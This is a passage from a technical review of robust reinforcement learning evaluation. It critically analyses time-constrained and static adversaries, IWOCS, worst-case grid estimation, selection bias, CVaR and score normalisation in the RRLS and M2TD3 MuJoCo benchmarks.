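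$$V(s,\omega)=\max_a\ \min_{\lVert b\rVert\le L}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_{\omega+b}}\big[V(s',\omega+b)\big]\Big\}$$

Repeatedly applying this equation converges to a solution without requiring rectangularity, but only if the policy observes the constants. Zouitine and colleagues call that version Oracle-TC. In Stacked-TC, the policy instead observes the previous state and action, which partly reveal the constants. In plain TC, it observes only the current state. Zouitine and colleagues added each version to both M2TD3 and RARL.

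The experiments used the three-constant sets for five robots, with each constant rescaled to between 0 and 1. In training and in the main test, L was 0.001, so a single constant could cross its whole range once in a 1,000-step episode. Hopper's torso, for example, could go from 0.1 to 3.0 kg in eight seconds. This is slow for an adversary, although a real robot's mass would rarely change so quickly.

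For the drifting test, Zouitine and colleagues froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary against it for 5 million steps. The policies' returns fell quickly and then levelled off, which suggests the adversaries had enough training. Zouitine and colleagues also ran the usual static tests on a grid of 1,000 robots. The table gives the mean over the five robots, scaled so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 in each test.

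| Method | Drifting | Static worst case | Static average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DR | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TC-RARL | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| TC-M2TD3 | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Stacked-TC-M2TD3 | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Oracle-TC-M2TD3 | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

TC-M2TD3 scored almost three times as high as M2TD3 on this scale in the drifting test and matched it in the static worst case. But the drifting scores are strangely close to the static averages, so this may not be a clear success for the time-constrained approach. The raw scores show the same pattern. For example, DR's Ant policies scored 7,247 against the drifting adversary and 7,501 on the static average, but only 20 in the static worst case.

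If the adversary could choose the starting constants, it could start at the static worst case and stay there, so the drifting score could hardly be higher than the static worst-case score, let alone 7,000 points higher. The episodes therefore most likely began at random constants, as Zouitine and colleagues report for their other drifting tests. If so, the test measures average performance over random starting constants, each followed by a small adversarial drift, and gives little information about the worst robot in the set.

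Training with slow drift would resemble DR if it also began at random constants, and TC-RARL's scores fit this well. Its drifting score is nearly the same as DR's, both overall and on HalfCheetah, where they scored 4,989 and 4,986. TC-M2TD3 scored 6,516 there. One difference is that TC-M2TD3's critic receives the constants, while the critics that train the DR and TC-RARL policies don't. Much of the gain may therefore come from giving the critic the constants rather than from the drift limit. Running DR with a critic that receives the constants would test this.

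TC-M2TD3 and M2TD3 tie overall in the static worst case, but their scores differ widely on individual robots. On HalfCheetah, TC-M2TD3 scored 3,287 against M2TD3's 2,032. Such gains don't help anyone whose robot resembles the Ant, on which TC-M2TD3 scored −271, slightly below plain TD3 and far below M2TD3's 2,323.

Zouitine and colleagues also tested the policies on preset patterns of change, which don't respond to what the robot does. In one, the constants wander at random by up to 0.1 per step, so they can cross a range in ten steps. Plain TD3 averaged 1,944 on Hopper in this test, compared with 733 over the fixed robots in the grid. Although dynamic uncertainty makes the worst case harder, fast random changes can be easier than a bad value that stays fixed, probably because no extreme lasts long.

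For policies that can't see the constants, Zouitine and colleagues prove a bound on how quickly the robust return can change over time. With rewards between 0 and 1, it changes per step by at most

$$L'=\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}L_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}L_r$$

where L_P limits the change in the transition probabilities and L_r the change in the rewards. This doesn't help much with MuJoCo. Its steps are deterministic, so any change that moves the next state at all, however slightly, shifts the entire probability from one point to another and makes L_P equal to 2. With γ = 0.99, the bound is then at least 19,800, although the discounted return can't exceed 100.

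### A sequence of static problems

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson avoid the switching adversary altogether. Their method, IWOCS (Incremental Worst-Case Search), trains ordinary policies on fixed robots:

1. Train an ordinary policy, with its critic, on one robot.
2. Search the set for the fixed constants at which the current policy earns least.
3. Train a new ordinary policy at those constants and add it to the collection.
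4. Combine the collection. In each state, compare the critics' estimates and use the policy whose own estimate is lowest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the worst return found matches the estimate.

Each critic estimates the return on a robot whose parameters stay fixed during the episode. In the two-phase example, the combined estimate is min(4, 4) = 4, which is correct for fixed parameters, whereas the robust Bellman equation gives 2.

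The theory behind the method still needs a rectangular set. For such sets,

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{p}J(\pi,p)=\min_{p}\max_{\pi}J(\pi,p)$$

so the best worst-case return equals the best return on the single hardest robot, and one can look for that robot with ordinary training. For a shared mass, the right-hand side is only an upper limit, because the heavy and light versions may need different actions. Zouitine and colleagues note that the MuJoCo sets aren't rectangular. They also point out that the method always settles down but may settle on the wrong answer.

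The IWOCS paper first tests its method on a small grid world in which wind pushes the agent back. IWOCS reached the same value as the standard dynamic method after two rounds. Wind strength, like friction, is a parameter shared across states, so the static and dynamic values could have differed. They probably agree because the strongest wind is the worst in every state, so an adversary that can change the wind during an episode gains nothing by doing so. Some robot constants may also have a single value that is worst in every state, and for those the choice between static and dynamic uncertainty makes no difference.

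The MuJoCo tests of IWOCS covered 11 of the M2TD3 uncertainty sets with two or three constants. IWOCS found its worst cases with an evolutionary search, and a variant called IWOCS\* used a grid. On a scale where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, the mean worst-case score was 1.88 for IWOCS and 2.04 for IWOCS\*. IWOCS\* had the highest score on seven of the 11 sets. On InvertedPendulum 2, both variants scored 2.82, which means they kept the pole up for about 1,000 steps, the maximum, even at the worst tested masses. M2TD3 managed 356 steps there. Every tested combination of pole and cart can therefore be balanced. On Hopper 2, IWOCS\* scored 6.52, which is more than 3,000 points, compared with 533 for M2TD3.

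IWOCS and IWOCS\* also had much higher average scores than the other methods, at 3.01 and 3.13 against 1.21 for DR. Ant was the exception, with IWOCS scoring −0.27 in the worst case on Ant 2, below plain TD3. Zouitine and colleagues suspect that near-zero mass and friction make the robot's movements too chaotic to learn from, although the Ant sets in the M2TD3 paper vary only masses.

Static training is only part of the reason for these gains. Each policy in the collection has a model that predicts the next state on its own robot, and IWOCS uses the policy only where the latest prediction was accurate. Zouitine and colleagues added this check to avoid using a policy in situations it hadn't trained on. But a model of a light robot will also mispredict a heavy one, so the check helps IWOCS identify which robot it is controlling. This gives IWOCS a form of memory, which helps when parameters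 stay fixed during an episode, whereas M2TD3's policy receives only the current state. IWOCS also trains with SAC, while M2TD3 builds on TD3.

The policies in the IWOCS collection together use as many training steps as the other methods (4 or 5 million), but this figure doesn't seem to include the search for worst cases, which a fair comparison would also count. One round of searching could take 6,000 episodes, or up to 6 million steps, because it runs six generations of 100 candidates for each of ten accuracy thresholds.

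### Adversaries that push the robot or alter its actions

The robust Bellman equation suits forces and disturbed actions much better than masses, because it assumes the adversary can change its choice at every step. Wind can change within a few hundredths of a second, but a robot's torso can't double in weight and halve again in that time. If the adversary can choose any force within its limits at each step, a push in one state doesn't restrict its choice in the next, so the uncertainty set is rectangular. Zouitine and colleagues likewise describe the disturbed actions of NR-MDP as a special case of a rectangular problem.

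RRLS includes one test of this kind. RARL and NR-MDP each train a policy and an adversary together, and after training, each policy plays ten episodes against its own adversary. (What the RARL adversary controls varies between papers.)

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RARL | 2,900 | −74 | 1,040 | 98,400 | 3,450 |
| NR-MDP | 5,580 | 10,990 | 3,140 | 93,700 | 5,170 |

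NR-MDP has the higher score on four of the five robots, yet in the static tests with changed masses and friction it had the lowest worst-case score on all five. Zouitine and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because the two methods trained on different uncertainty sets. A high score can also come from a weak or badly trained adversary rather than a robust policy. NR-MDP scored 10,990 on HalfCheetah, more than the roughly 10,200 that Tanabe and colleagues' TD3 policy earned on the unmodified robot with no adversary, so NR-MDP's adversary can't have done much harm.

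A fairer test gives all the adversaries the same powers and trains a new one against each finished policy. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for force adversaries on four DeepMind Control Suite tasks. Its method, also called UACER, trains five critics at once and uses the mean of their estimates plus a bonus for disagreement between them. The bonus shrinks during training. UACER builds on QARL, which gradually makes the adversary more rational during training. The table shows the return against the new adversary, with the spread over five seeds.

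| Method | Cartpole | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RARL | 107 ± 183 | 258 ± 50 | 14 ± 16 | 268 ± 52 |
| QARL | 111 ± 189 | 254 ± 47 | 9 ± 8 | 293 ± 42 |
| UACER | 335 ± 7 | 342 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 | 313 ± 30 |

UACER is clearly ahead on the first three tasks, but its lead on Cheetah is smaller than the spread between seeds. A better-trained adversary might do more damage, so these scores are only upper limits on the true worst-case scores. Wu and colleagues left out plain SAC because it has no adversarial part, although one can train a new adversary against any frozen policy. Without SAC's score, it's hard to tell how much adversarial training helped.

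The other main test has no adversary. It varies physical properties such as mass and friction, keeps them fixed during each episode, and reports the average return. It therefore doesn't show how the policies would do under the worst setting of these properties, or if masses changed during an episode.

Kim and Shibuya (2026), in *Accelerating Action-Robust Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient via Parallel Optimization*, also train against one kind of disturbance and test on another. Their method, EAR-DDPG, solves the NR-MDP problem without training an adversary network. At each step, it evaluates the critic at every corner of the action range, where each control signal is at its minimum or maximum, and uses the corner with the lowest value as the adversary's action. Hopper has three control signals, so it has only eight corners. HumanoidStandup has 17 control signals and 131,072 corners, so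 the method would need some change to work there.

Kim and Shibuya justify the shortcut by treating the critic as linear or convex in the adversary's action. But a convex function can have its minimum in the interior, so the argument holds only if the critic is concave. Concavity is plausible near an action that the robot's policy has chosen to maximise the critic's value, though it's an approximation that may fail elsewhere.

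Kim and Shibuya trained with the adversary controlling 10% of each action and tested on Hopper with body masses from 0.1 to 2.1 times normal. EAR-DDPG took 3.69 seconds per 1,000 training steps, 44% less than the 6.54 seconds of a version that updates a trained adversary as often as the policy. They judge the two about equally robust from heat maps of the returns. Updating the trained adversary a tenth as often took 3.67 seconds, about the same as EAR-DDPG, so the case for EAR-DDPG depends on its being more robust than that version. The evidence for this is thin because they tested only one robot and gave no worst-case figures.

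### Which model suits a real robot?

Static uncertainty suits differences that exist before the episode starts, such as manufacturing errors or a replacement part. It also suits wear if episodes are short. Tanabe and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that ages so slowly that its dynamics hardly change within one episode. If a joint drifts through 1% of its range in an hour, and each step lasts 0.008 seconds, it drifts about 0.00000002 of the range per step, around 45,000 times slower than the drift in the time-constrained tests. A static test is accurate enough for such a robot, and a policy that infers the robot's condition from the first few steps may do better than one that is cautious throughout.

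A drift limit makes more sense for a tank that empties while the robot carries it, or a motor that loses strength as it heats up. The limit should come from measurements. An engineer can divide the largest plausible change per second by the width of the range, then multiply by the length of a time step, to get the limit per step as a fraction of the range. The engineer also has to choose the starting value, because a test that starts from random values can miss the case where the robot is already in bad condition.

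Wind, collisions and faulty commands can change from one step to the next, so a dynamic adversary with realistic limits on its forces or actions is a reasonable model. It may still be too pessimistic, since the timing of real gusts doesn't depend on whether the robot is off balance.

Some common cases fit none of these models well. A robot that picks up a box gets heavier suddenly, but only once. A drift limit forbids the jump, while a fully dynamic adversary could add and remove the box at every step. Limiting the number of changes per episode would model this better. Floor friction depends on where the robot is standing. A robot that crosses from carpet to wet tiles encounters two friction values in one episode, but the friction of each patch stays the same. If the robot's state includes its position, this case comes close to Iyengar's static adversary on a rectangular set. The standard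 Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah tasks use a single friction value for the whole floor, so they don't test this.

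## Estimating the worst case from a grid

A worst-case score estimates the minimum over the whole uncertainty set, but a test can run only some of the robots in the set, each for a few episodes. The score will be too high if untested robots do worse than the tested ones, while random variation between episodes biases it downward.

### The standard procedure

With ten values per constant, Tanabe and colleagues test K = 10, 100 or 1,000 robots, each for n = 30 episodes, and take the lowest average return:

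$$\hat R_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}R_{k,j},\qquad \hat R_{\text{worst}}=\min_{1\le k\le K}\hat R_k$$

In RRLS, Zouitine and colleagues do the same with five episodes per robot.

With ten values for each of three constants and 30 episodes per robot, testing one policy takes 30,000 episodes, or up to 30 million simulation steps, six times as many as training it. With five episodes per robot, testing takes roughly as many steps as training. Each additional constant multiplies the number of steps by ten. RRLS lets users change 13 masses on the Ant, and a grid with ten values for each would contain ten trillion robots.

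The placement of the ten values also matters. Tanabe and colleagues' HalfCheetah 1 test includes friction 4.0, the top of the range, so their grid seems to include both ends. SuReLI instead describes dividing each range into ten segments, which have eleven boundaries, so a list of ten boundary values has to leave one out.

The IWOCS results suggest that the grid may leave out the upper limit of each range. For HumanoidStandup 2, Zouitine and colleagues list the worst robot found in each round of the search. In all ten runs, the worst robot from the first round has a foot mass of 7.21 and a torso mass of 14.41. Starting at 0.1 and taking nine steps, each a tenth of the range, gives exactly these values. One more step would reach the upper limits of 8.0 and 16.0. The worst robot was therefore at the edge of the grid, and a heavier one just outside it could be even worse.

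If the RRLS test lists use the same spacing, they never reach the upper limits, and 27% of a three-constant box lies beyond the last tested value of at least one constant. Users can print the lists to check.

### What falls between the grid points

Suppose a policy makes the robot fall whenever friction lies in a band 2% of the range wide. Neighbouring grid values are 11% of the range apart, so the chance that one lands in the band is only about 18%. Adding two more constants to the grid gives 1,000 robots but doesn't improve that chance, because the robots still share the same ten friction values. If the 1,000 robots were drawn at random instead, each would have a different friction value, and about 20 of those values would lie in the band.

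A grid does give a guarantee if the return changes slowly enough. For one constant, let *h* be the distance between neighbouring values and *L* the most that the return can change per unit of the constant. If the grid includes both ends, no robot is more than *h*/2 from a tested one, so

$$\min_{\omega\in\Omega}J(\pi,\omega)\ \ge\ \min_{k}J(\pi,\omega_k)-\tfrac{1}{2}Lh$$

Nobody knows *L* for these robots, and it is probably very large. A Hopper either stays up or falls, so a small change in friction could lower its return by thousands of points.

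### Corners, random draws and active search

The alternative that takes the least computation is to test only the corners of the box. With three constants, there are eight. This finds the worst case if, for example, raising a given constant always helps or always hurts. The evidence suggests this often isn't true. During M2TD3 training on HalfCheetah 1, the worst friction Tanabe and colleagues tested moved between 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0, and a corner test would never try 0.5. In four of the ten IWOCS runs on HumanoidStandup 2, later rounds found a worst robot with the lightest possible foot but a torso of 8 to 13 kg, well inside the torso's range.

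Random sampling has the advantage that the number of draws needed depends only on the fraction of the set where the policy fails, not on the number of constants. If that fraction is *p*, about 3/*p* draws give a 95% chance of hitting at least one failure. For a 1% fraction, that is 299 robots. Random draws rarely land near corners, though. The region within 10% of a given corner along each of three constants makes up 0.1% of the box and takes about 3,000 draws to find with the same confidence. With five constants, it takes about 300,000. For three constants, testing the eight corners and 300 random robots would cover both corner failures and more widespread ones fairly well, with less than a third as many tests as the full grid.

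Active search uses the results so far to decide which robot to test next. IWOCS uses an evolutionary search, CMA-ES, which draws a batch of robots, keeps those with the lowest returns and draws the next batch around them. Zouitine and colleagues chose it because it can escape local minima and can handle more constants than a grid. They kept the grid version, IWOCS\*, as a safe baseline. IWOCS\* had the higher worst-case score on nine of the 11 sets, although many of the gaps are within the noise. The final test also used a grid. If it was the same grid, IWOCS\* had the advantage of searching for weaknesses during training on exactly the robots in the test. Testing both versions on robots between the grid points would remove this advantage.

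Another way to search is to use M2TD3's critic, which can estimate the return of any robot without running it. Tanabe and colleagues warn that the robot the critic rates worst may not be the true worst. The critic may be poorly trained, the search may stop early, and the critic's estimates don't exactly match the total reward. It is safer to use the critic to pick candidate robots and then run them in the simulator.

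For forces that change at every step, the search means training an adversary against the frozen policy. Tanabe and colleagues trained three adversaries per policy, each for 2 million steps. Because an adversary can get worse later in training, they recorded the policy's return every 100,000 steps and took the lowest of the 60 readings. On Hopper, TD3's return fell from 3,480 without disturbance to 500 in this search, and M2TD3's fell from 3,250 to 2,640. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) also reports its final scores against a new adversary trained on the frozen policy, over four MuJoCo tasks and five seeds. Its method, RACER, beat all the baselines in that test.

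Apart from noise, the lowest score a search finds is only an upper bound on the true worst-case score, so a fair comparison needs the same search effort for every method's policies.

### Why the lowest average is too low

Even if the grid contained the worst robot, the lowest average would tend to be too low. Each average is partly luck, and taking the minimum favours robots that had bad luck. In symbols, with J_k for the true average return on robot *k*,

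$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_k \hat R_k\Big]\ \le\ \min_k J_k$$

The bias is easiest to calculate when the policy is equally good on every robot. Suppose the standard deviation of returns across episodes is 500. The standard error of each average is then 500/√30 ≈ 91 with 30 episodes and 500/√5 ≈ 224 with five. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, the expected minimum is a fixed number of standard errors below the true mean return.

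| Robots tested | Standard errors below the truth | Bias with 30 episodes | Bias with 5 episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | −140 | −344 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −229 | −561 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −296 | −725 |

With 1,000 robots, the same policy would thus score about 430 points lower with five episodes per robot than with 30.

Small Hopper 1 provides a rough check on the assumed standard deviation of 500 points per episode. If Tanabe and colleagues changed only the floor's friction, all ten test robots were identical, and the gap between the average and worst-case scores came entirely from selection bias. TD3's gap was 130 points. Dividing by 1.54 and multiplying by √30 gives a standard deviation of about 460 per episode. The same calculation gives about 280 for M2TD3, 750 for SoftM2TD3 and only 70 for DR, though the DR figure is very rough because the published scores are rounded to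 the nearest 10. So 500 is a reasonable order of magnitude, but the noise seems to depend heavily on the policy.

*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) notes that the randomness in the standard MuJoCo tasks comes only from the starting state. A small difference in that state has little lasting effect on a stable gait, but it can determine whether a policy on the verge of falling does fall.

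Falls also make the bias worse than the table suggests, because they skew the returns. If a policy has a 10% chance of falling in each episode, and earns 300 when it falls and 3,000 otherwise, its true average is 2,730 on every robot. With five episodes on each of 1,000 robots, at least one robot will almost certainly fall three times, and sometimes one falls four times, so the expected worst-case score is about 1,180. With 30 episodes per robot, it is about 2,160.

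The bias is much smaller when one robot is clearly worse than the rest, because noise won't change which robot scores lowest. This puts max-min methods at a disadvantage. Training that keeps raising the lowest return tends to leave many robots nearly tied for worst, and the bias is largest when hundreds of robots are tied. If the episodes are equally noisy, the bias lowers the score of a DR policy with one bad corner of the grid by less. This might partly explain some of the cases where DR matches or beats M2TD3 on worst-case score, but the published figures don't include the spread between episodes needed to check.

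A simple way to remove the selection bias is to rerun the chosen robot with fresh episodes and report the new average. With 300 fresh episodes and a standard deviation of 500, the standard error is 29, and the rerun adds only 1% to a 30,000-episode test. The new average may still slightly overestimate the grid's minimum, because the chosen robot may not be the worst one. Since the original minimum tends to be too low and the rerun too high, together they roughly bracket the true minimum.

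With only five episodes per robot, the first choice is unreliable. It is better to rerun the 20 lowest-scoring robots with 100 episodes each, pick the lowest of those, and score it on a third batch of episodes. Using the same starting states for every robot may also help. If a bad start hurts all robots alike, it lowers all their averages and affects the choice between them less.

Reruns can also reveal mistakes. In four of the ten IWOCS runs on HumanoidStandup 2, the results table lists two returns for what appears to be the same policy on the same robot, one of at least 138,000 and one of 56,700. The lower figure is exactly what the default policy scored on that robot. IWOCS uses the default policy when none of its specialists seems to fit, so the search may have been testing that policy.

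### Minimum first or average first

Researchers train several policies per method, so they must combine results across both robots and seeds. The order in which they do this affects the result, as this invented example with two seeds shows.

| Robot | Policy from seed 1 | Policy from seed 2 | Mean of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 200 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Normal | 2,400 | 2,600 | 2,500 |
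| Heavy | 2,200 | 400 | 1,300 |
| *Lowest* | 200 | 400 | 1,100 |

Taking each policy's minimum first and then averaging gives (200 + 400)/2 = 300. Averaging over the seeds first and then taking the minimum gives 1,100. The second figure can never be lower than the first:

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\min_k \hat R_{i,k}\ \le\ \min_k\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\hat R_{i,k}$$

The two are equal only if some robot is the worst, or tied for worst, for every seed.

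A robot runs only one policy, so each policy's minimum across robots should normally be found before averaging across policies. In the example, both policies have a robot on which they nearly fail, and a score of 1,100 does not show this. Averaging first identifies the robot that the training method handles worst overall, which can help someone who wants to improve the method. It is also less noisy, because each robot's average covers ten policies and 300 episodes. In the equal-scores example with 1,000 robots, the bias from episode noise would shrink from 296 points to about 94.

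Tanabe and colleagues take the minimum score of each trained policy as its worst case, then report the mean and standard error of these minimums over ten policies. The dashed lines in their plots instead mark the lowest point of the curve after averaging over seeds, so they should be higher than the worst-case scores in the tables.

RRLS most likely calculates worst-case scores in the same order as the M2TD3 tables, though Zouitine and colleagues don't give a formula. They describe the scores as averaged across ten independent runs, which implies that each run had its own worst-case score. Their time-constrained study reports identical static scores for the methods the two papers share, and it describes each trained agent running five episodes at every grid point. The evaluation code would show which order they used.

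### Percentiles, tail averages and curves

The minimum depends on a single robot, which may be one that no policy could control. Two ways to avoid this problem are to measure regret and to use more of the results. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) call worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent. They point to softer objectives that use only a chosen fraction of the uncertainty set, and their own method optimizes the average over the set.

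The simplest softer score is a low percentile. With 1,000 robots, the 5th percentile is roughly the 50th lowest average. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the lowest averages up to a chosen share α:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\hat R_{(k)},\qquad m=\alpha K$$

where R̂₍₁₎ is the lowest average, R̂₍₂₎ the next lowest, and so on. In another invented example, policy A scores 0 on ten of 1,000 robots and 3,000 on the others. Policy B scores 1,000 on 100 robots and 3,000 on the others.

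| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case score | 0 | 1,000 |
| 5th percentile | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| CVaR at 5% | 2,400 | 1,000 |
| Average score | 2,970 | 2,800 |

The 5th percentile doesn't reflect A's ten failures and would be the same however bad they were. CVaR includes them but averages them with 40 good results, so a reader can't tell ten total failures from 50 mild ones. The worst-case score doesn't show that B does badly on ten times as many robots as A.

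Both softer measures also depend on how much each robot counts, whereas the minimum depends only on which robots are included. Suppose an Ant policy fails whenever the front left leg is lighter than nominal, and such legs make up 1% of the mass range. With uniform random draws, about 1% of the robots would fail, so the 5th percentile would miss the failure. On a ten-value grid, a tenth of the robots have the lightest leg mass, so the 5th percentile would catch it.

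Noise also biases the 5th percentile and CVaR downward, but the bias hardly grows with the size of the grid. If every robot has the same true score, the 5th percentile is about 1.64 standard errors too low and CVaR at 5% is about 2.06 too low. With 30 episodes per robot, these biases are 150 and 188 points. On a ten-robot test, though, CVaR at 10% is the same as the minimum.

All these scores start from an average over episodes, which can hide occasional falls by a robot that usually does well. CVaR can also average the worst episodes on one robot instead of the worst robots in a set. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* trains policies on a mixture of the mean and CVaR of the return, which improved results on its HalfCheetah and Walker tasks. A paper that reports a CVaR should therefore specify whether it is taken over episodes or robots.

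When only one constant varies, plotting the whole curve is clearest. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plots average return against each physical constant, with standard errors over five runs. Its method, AD-RRL, mostly matches or beats the others as the robot departs from nominal, but on InvertedPendulum its return declines at high cart masses, where most of the other methods fail. A single score would not show where performance starts to decline. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* plots similar curves from 20 episodes per policy. For Hopper, it follows Pinto and colleagues (2017) in varying torso mass and friction, to avoid picking constants that favour its own method.

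Curves can also hide failures. They usually vary one constant and leave the rest at their nominal values, so they miss failures that occur only when, for example, the torso is heavy and the floor is slippery. Most also average over seeds at each point. If the policy from each seed fails at a different mass, the averaged curve can look fairly flat, and its lowest point is higher than the average of the policies' individual worst scores.

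Three constants give too many combinations to plot, but researchers could publish the average for each policy on each robot. Ten policies on 1,000 robots give 10,000 averages, which fit in a small file. If the file also included the spread between episodes, readers could calculate any of these measures in either order and estimate the selection bias.

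## Normalised scores, averages and error bars

For the main RRLS comparison, Zouitine and colleagues trained TD3, DR, M2TD3, RARL and NR-MDP for five million steps on each of five robots, with ten seeds per method. They tested every policy on the robot's three-constant set. For each method and robot, the table gives the mean and standard deviation of the ten policies' worst-case scores.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker |
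| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3 | −124 ± 824 | −546 ± 159 | 69 ± 43 | 64,577 ± 16,607 | 114 ± 211 |
| DR | 20 ± 395 | 2,211 ± 916 | 245 ± 167 | 64,887 ± 30,049 | 1,318 ± 778 |
| M2TD3 | 2,323 ± 649 | 2,032 ± 410 | 274 ± 132 | 71,901 ± 24,317 | 2,214 ± 1,330 |
| RARL | 960 ± 744 | −212 ± 219 | 170 ± 46 | 67,822 ± 21,555 | 360 ± 186 |
| NR-MDP | −745 ± 485 | −819 ± 63 | 6 ± 9 | 48,318 ± 11,093 | 16 ± 4 |

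HumanoidStandup's large returns would dominate a plain average of each row. RARL's average (13,820) is slightly higher than DR's (13,736), even though DR is far ahead on HalfCheetah and Walker. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) describes the same problem in a benchmark of humanoid tasks, where success requires a return of 12,000 on one task and 700 on another.

### The normalisation formula

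To put the robots on one scale, Zouitine and colleagues convert each raw score *v* as follows:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{v-v_{\text{TD3}}}{\lvert v_{\text{M2TD3}}-v_{\text{TD3}}\rvert}$$

TD3 therefore scores 0 on every robot, and M2TD3 scores 1 wherever it beats TD3. DR's score on Ant is (19.78 + 123.64) / (2,322.73 + 123.64) = 143.42 / 2,446.37 = 0.06. The table below shows all the worst-case scores after normalisation. Its last row gives the number of raw points in one normalised unit.

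| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DR | 0.06 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| NR-MDP | −0.25 | −0.11 | −0.31 | −2.22 | −0.05 | −0.59 |
| *Points per unit* | 2,446 | 2,578 | 204 | 7,324 | 2,100 | |

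These values match the published ones apart from small rounding differences for NR-MDP. Some of NR-MDP's other published figures have larger errors. Its normalised standard deviations on HalfCheetah and Hopper are published as 0.24 and 0.4, but the raw table gives 0.02 and 0.04, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. Its average-case score on Ant is published as 0.44 but should be 0.54. None of these differences changes the ranking.

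### Standard deviation and standard error

The ± figures in RRLS are standard deviations, which describe how much policies from different seeds differ. The standard error describes how precisely the runs determine a method's mean score:

$$\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

With ten seeds, M2TD3's standard deviation of 649 on Ant corresponds to a standard error of 649/√10, or about 205. More seeds shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation. The standard deviation is relevant to someone who plans to train one policy and use it, while someone comparing two training methods needs the standard error. Tanabe and colleagues report standard errors in their tables, so comparing their ± figures directly with the standard deviations from RRLS would make the RRLS results look about three times noisier than they are.

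A 95% confidence interval extends further than one standard error either side of the mean. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses the common approximation of 1.96 standard errors. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the t-distribution corrects for this and gives 2.26 instead. With 2.26, M2TD3's interval on Walker runs from about 1,260 to 3,170. It covers only the variation between runs, not the downward bias from taking the minimum of noisy averages.

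In the column that averages over the five robots, RRLS gives M2TD3's score as 1.0 ± 1.01. The 1.01 is the mean of the five standard deviations, which isn't the uncertainty of anything. If the runs are independent, the standard error of a five-robot average is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{5}\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2+s_3^2+s_4^2+s_5^2}{10}}$$

which gives 0.22 for M2TD3 and 0.27 for DR. The published figures therefore make the averages look four or five times less certain than this formula does. The formula is too optimistic in another way, because it treats the length of a unit as known exactly.

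### When the unit is mostly noise

On HumanoidStandup, the gap between M2TD3 and TD3 is 7,324 points, and M2TD3's standard deviation is 24,317. Dividing the standard deviation by the gap gives a normalised standard deviation of 3.32, on a scale where the target score is 1. (Zouitine and colleagues mislabel this figure as a variance.) HumanoidStandup contributes about 92% of the variance in M2TD3's five-robot average, so normalising has reduced its effect on the mean but not on the noise.

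The unit of the scale, the gap between M2TD3 and TD3, is just as uncertain. The standard error of a difference between two methods is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), here about 9,300 points, which is larger than the gap of 7,324. Even if the true gap is 7,324, about one repeat of the experiment in five would find M2TD3 below TD3. In those repeats, the absolute value in the formula would still give higher returns higher scores, but M2TD3 would score −1.

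Suppose M2TD3's mean on HumanoidStandup had come out one standard error lower, at 64,211, with every other result unchanged. That much bad luck or more happens about one time in six. The gap to TD3 would shrink to 366 points, and the scores would become:

| Method | HumanoidStandup, as published | HumanoidStandup, after the change | Five-robot mean, as published | Five-robot mean, after the change |
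| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RARL | 0.44 | 8.86 | 0.33 | 2.01 |
| DR | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| NR-MDP | −2.22 | −44.4 | −0.59 | −9.03 |

RARL would rank first overall and M2TD3 third, even though RARL's policies hadn't changed at all.

This weakness of normalising by a measured gap or score has been known since at least 2012, when *The Arcade Learning Environment* described dividing Atari game scores by the score of a player that presses buttons at random. In Freeway, a random player scores almost nothing, so learning programs that scored between 10 and 20 got normalised scores in the thousands.

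Removing HumanoidStandup doesn't change the order of the five RRLS methods. The means become 1 for M2TD3, 0.64 for DR, 0.30 for RARL, 0 for TD3 and −0.18 for NR-MDP. M2TD3's lead over DR shrinks from 0.48 to 0.36, but the evidence for it gets stronger because, by the formula above, the lead rises from 1.4 to 3.3 standard errors.

The order does change in the time-constrained study, where Zouitine and colleagues used the same normalisation for 12 methods. Oracle M2TD3, which is M2TD3 with a policy that can observe the physical constants, had the highest mean worst-case score, 1.31, because it scored 3.9 ± 3.65 on HumanoidStandup. Its mean over the other four robots is 0.66, the eighth best.

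### Fixed reference scores

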